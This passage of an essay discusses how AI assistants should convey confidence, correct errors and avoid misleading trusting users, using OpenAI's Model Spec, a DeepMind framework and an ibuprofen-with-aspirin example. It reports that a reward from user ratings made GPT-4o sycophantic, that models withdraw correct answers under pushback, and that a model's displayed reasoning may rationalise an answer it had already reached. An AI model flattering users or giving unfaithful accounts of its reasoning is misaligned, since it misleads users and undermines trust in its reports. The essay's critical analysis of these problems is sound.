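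In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also wants its models to consider what a user might think on reflection, given relevant information or consequences she had overlooked, such as regretting an angry email. The model may raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. We can also ask what she would think, on reflection, about relying on the assistant. If she knew the error rate and the stakes, she would probably be happy to trust an unchecked answer about pancakes but not one about her heart medicine. The assistant can give her that information and let her decide.

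Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a man who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a chocolate fondant. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and to place the order if he does. Similarly, an assistant could give the user with the sore back one clear warning about aspirin without repeating it in every later reply.

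In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A harder case would be a user who says she hates caveats and wants a yes or no about her heart medicine. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier edition ranked "Do not lie" as a user-level rule but "Express uncertainty" only as a guideline. Users have to override a user-level rule explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. Her impatience might therefore be enough to remove a hedge, even though unjustified confidence can mislead her as badly as a false statement. Here the assistant can satisfy her without misleading her by answering, "No, not unless your pharmacist or doctor agrees."

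CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models as a written set of principles to guide their behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Rules help users who trust too readily because outsiders can check fairly easily whether a model follows a rule against false statements. But true statements can also mislead these users in many ways, and a model with a general disposition to be honest might avoid some that no rule mentions.

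Publishing a standard doesn't ensure that models meet it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, and the company repeated in October that its models do not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published specifications, reports significant gaps. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

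OpenAI was still working on the problem 18 months later. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a 29 October update meant to make GPT-6 less flattering. The update applied to free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and people who weren't signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. The note gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how much the model improved.

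### The DeepMind framework

Marchal and colleagues propose a more general standard. They think future AI agents that pursue knowledge with little supervision should be demonstrably competent, make claims that others can test, and behave as an intellectually virtuous person would. These agents are their main concern, but much of this also applies to a chatbot that answers questions.

Demonstrable competence means that experts have tested the system in a particular field and it has met an agreed threshold before wide release. The system should also keep its information consistent as facts change. When it is updated to include a new pope, for example, it should also revise related claims about the Church's views. Copilot failed a simpler version of this test when it named Francis as the current pope while also stating that he had died.

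The second requirement is falsifiability. Besides listing its sources, the assistant should let a user find out how it reached its conclusion, which tools it used and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For example, "Ibuprofen is fine for most sore backs" meets this standard much better if the assistant adds "but not if you take daily aspirin, unless a pharmacist or doctor agrees". A user who takes aspirin can then see that the general advice doesn't apply to her, even if she hadn't thought to mention it.

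For Marchal and colleagues, epistemically virtuous behaviour includes avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to revise one's beliefs. They judge this by how a system behaves, not by whether it has beliefs or good intentions, so their standard is usable even if chatbots can't testify. They concede that current models' honesty is still limited and brittle.

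The framework doesn't define how competent an assistant must be. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide what rate of factual error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. Until someone sets those thresholds, a developer can call its assistant competent without saying what would count as failure.

### An answer about ibuprofen and aspirin

Suppose the user with the sore back mentions her daily aspirin and asks whether she can add ibuprofen. A good answer contains several claims, and the assistant has better grounds for some than for others.

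| Claim | Basis | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| She shouldn't combine them without advice | An NHS page the assistant has just opened | "The NHS advises against this unless a pharmacist or doctor agrees." |
| Ibuprofen can interfere with aspirin | A Patient.info page it has just opened | "Ibuprofen can stop aspirin from thinning your blood properly." |
| What a single tablet would do to her | No source, and it doesn't know her medical history | "I can't tell you whether one tablet would matter in your case." |

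She learns from this wording that the warning is well supported and that the assistant doesn't know what one tablet would do. She wouldn't learn either from a general notice that the answer may contain mistakes. Such wording is harder to get right than it looks because, according to Marchal and colleagues, current models often confuse established facts with inferences, opinions and speculation.

It is safer for the assistant to state what each claim rests on, which the user can check, than to express its confidence in words or percentages. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious. Percentages can suggest a precision the model doesn't have, and some users find them hard to interpret. In tests of five commercial models,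 Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44%.

Human speakers have an incentive not to overstate their confidence. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were more persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in those who hedged held up better. This incentive is weak for an assistant when users don't discover its mistakes, and they usually wouldn't discover one about ibuprofen and aspirin.

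The assistant should tell the user whether it opened a page or answered from its training. If a search failed, it should say so and not write "I found no problems". But the model's own account of its work isn't enough, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* discovered. Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model displays can be a plausible explanation for an answer it had already reached. A search log kept by the software is better evidence, especially if the user can open the same pages.

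Some products now make this easier. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated medical index and return findings with citations, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. The models are for developers who build on OpenAI's models, so the user would benefit only if a company such as the pharmacy chain adopted them.

An assistant can apply the checking rule on the user's behalf. It should refer her to a pharmacist if that could prevent a serious mistake with little effort, but it needn't do so for every question about medicines. If she hadn't mentioned her aspirin, the assistant should first have asked whether she was taking anything else.

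A referral shouldn't replace the answer. Mowshowitz notes that the earlier edition of the Spec asked models to give information without giving regulated advice, such as a doctor's. The October 2025 edition also commits OpenAI to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information (OpenAI, 2025). If the assistant only tells a user on daily aspirin to consult a professional about adding another painkiller, she gets no such information and might take the tablets while she waits for the pharmacy to open. The assistant should tell her not to combine the medicines for now, explain why, and suggest that she ask the pharmacist which painkiller is suitable with aspirin.

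In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, models from 2024 were much worse at choosing the right kind of care than at naming a relevant condition, so a developer should test a model's referrals separately from its medical knowledge.

**How to correct an earlier error.** Suppose the assistant told her that the combination was safe and then finds the NHS page later in the same conversation. It should begin by admitting the error and telling her what to do: "My earlier answer was wrong. Please don't take any more ibuprofen until you've spoken to a pharmacist or doctor." If it gave only the new advice, a trusting user might not notice that it contradicts the old. The assistant should then ask whether she has already taken any ibuprofen and briefly explain the mistake.

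The assistant also has to withdraw any advice that depended on the mistake, such as a schedule for taking both medicines over the next week. This is the same problem as updating related beliefs about the pope. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that models generally couldn't correct their own errors without outside feedback. Today's models can search for such feedback, so the finding better supports having them consult a source than assuming they can't correct themselves.

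If she has already closed the conversation, an assistant with memory could raise the error when she next returns. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) illustrates OpenAI's guidance on memory with a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use her earlier remark that she values predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets her correct it. An assistant that remembers the user's aspirin could likewise write, "I'm assuming you still take aspirin every day."

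**How to answer "Are you sure?"** The question contains no new information about the medicines, so it shouldn't change the assistant's answer by itself, but it is a good reason to look again. The assistant should open a source if it can and report what it finds, whether or not that supports its first answer. If it can't, it should tell her: "I haven't been able to check this, and asking me again won't make my answer more reliable. A pharmacist can confirm it."

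Two common replies would serve her badly. "Yes, I'm sure" gives her more confidence without more evidence, and "You're right, I apologise" withdraws an answer that may have been correct. The University College London tests suggest that the second mistake is common. But under OpenAI's Spec, Newsroom America reports, models should approach questions objectively by default and should not take a side merely because they think the user wants to hear it.

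### Signs of vulnerability

The argument from predictable trust seems to imply that an assistant should take more care with some users. A user who says she is 13, has a high fever, or always does what the assistant tells her is less likely to notice a mistake. A pharmacist who heard any of this would speak more plainly and make sure the user understood.

An assistant has to be more careful than a pharmacist about inferring vulnerability from clues. Suppose 2% of users are in serious distress, and a system correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Only about a quarter of flagged users would be in distress. If the assistant gave all flagged users vaguer answers or refused to discuss medicines with them, it would mostly fail people who didn't need protection. It would also fail those in distress, who may have nobody else to ask late at night.

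An assistant should be held to the same standard of honesty with every user. If it were careful about its confidence only with users who seemed vulnerable, it would mislead the trusting users who didn't. Clubic quotes a principle from the Spec that fits this view, that a user should never have to wonder whether she would have received a better answer without personalisation.

The assistant can still adapt how it helps. With a feverish user, it can put the instruction first, keep the reply short and ask whether someone is with her. With a child, it can suggest asking a parent before taking any medicine. These changes do little harm if the assistant has misjudged the user, so weak signs are enough to justify them. More intrusive steps, such as refusing a request, need stronger grounds, like a user's clear statement that she intends to harm herself.

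A man who turns to an assistant late at night with his wife's messages needs honesty more than reassurance. The assistant should tell him that it has seen only his side and can't know from a few messages whether she is having an affair. It would owe a calm user the same answer, but because he is distressed, it should answer gently and perhaps suggest that he talk to a friend before he accuses her of anything.
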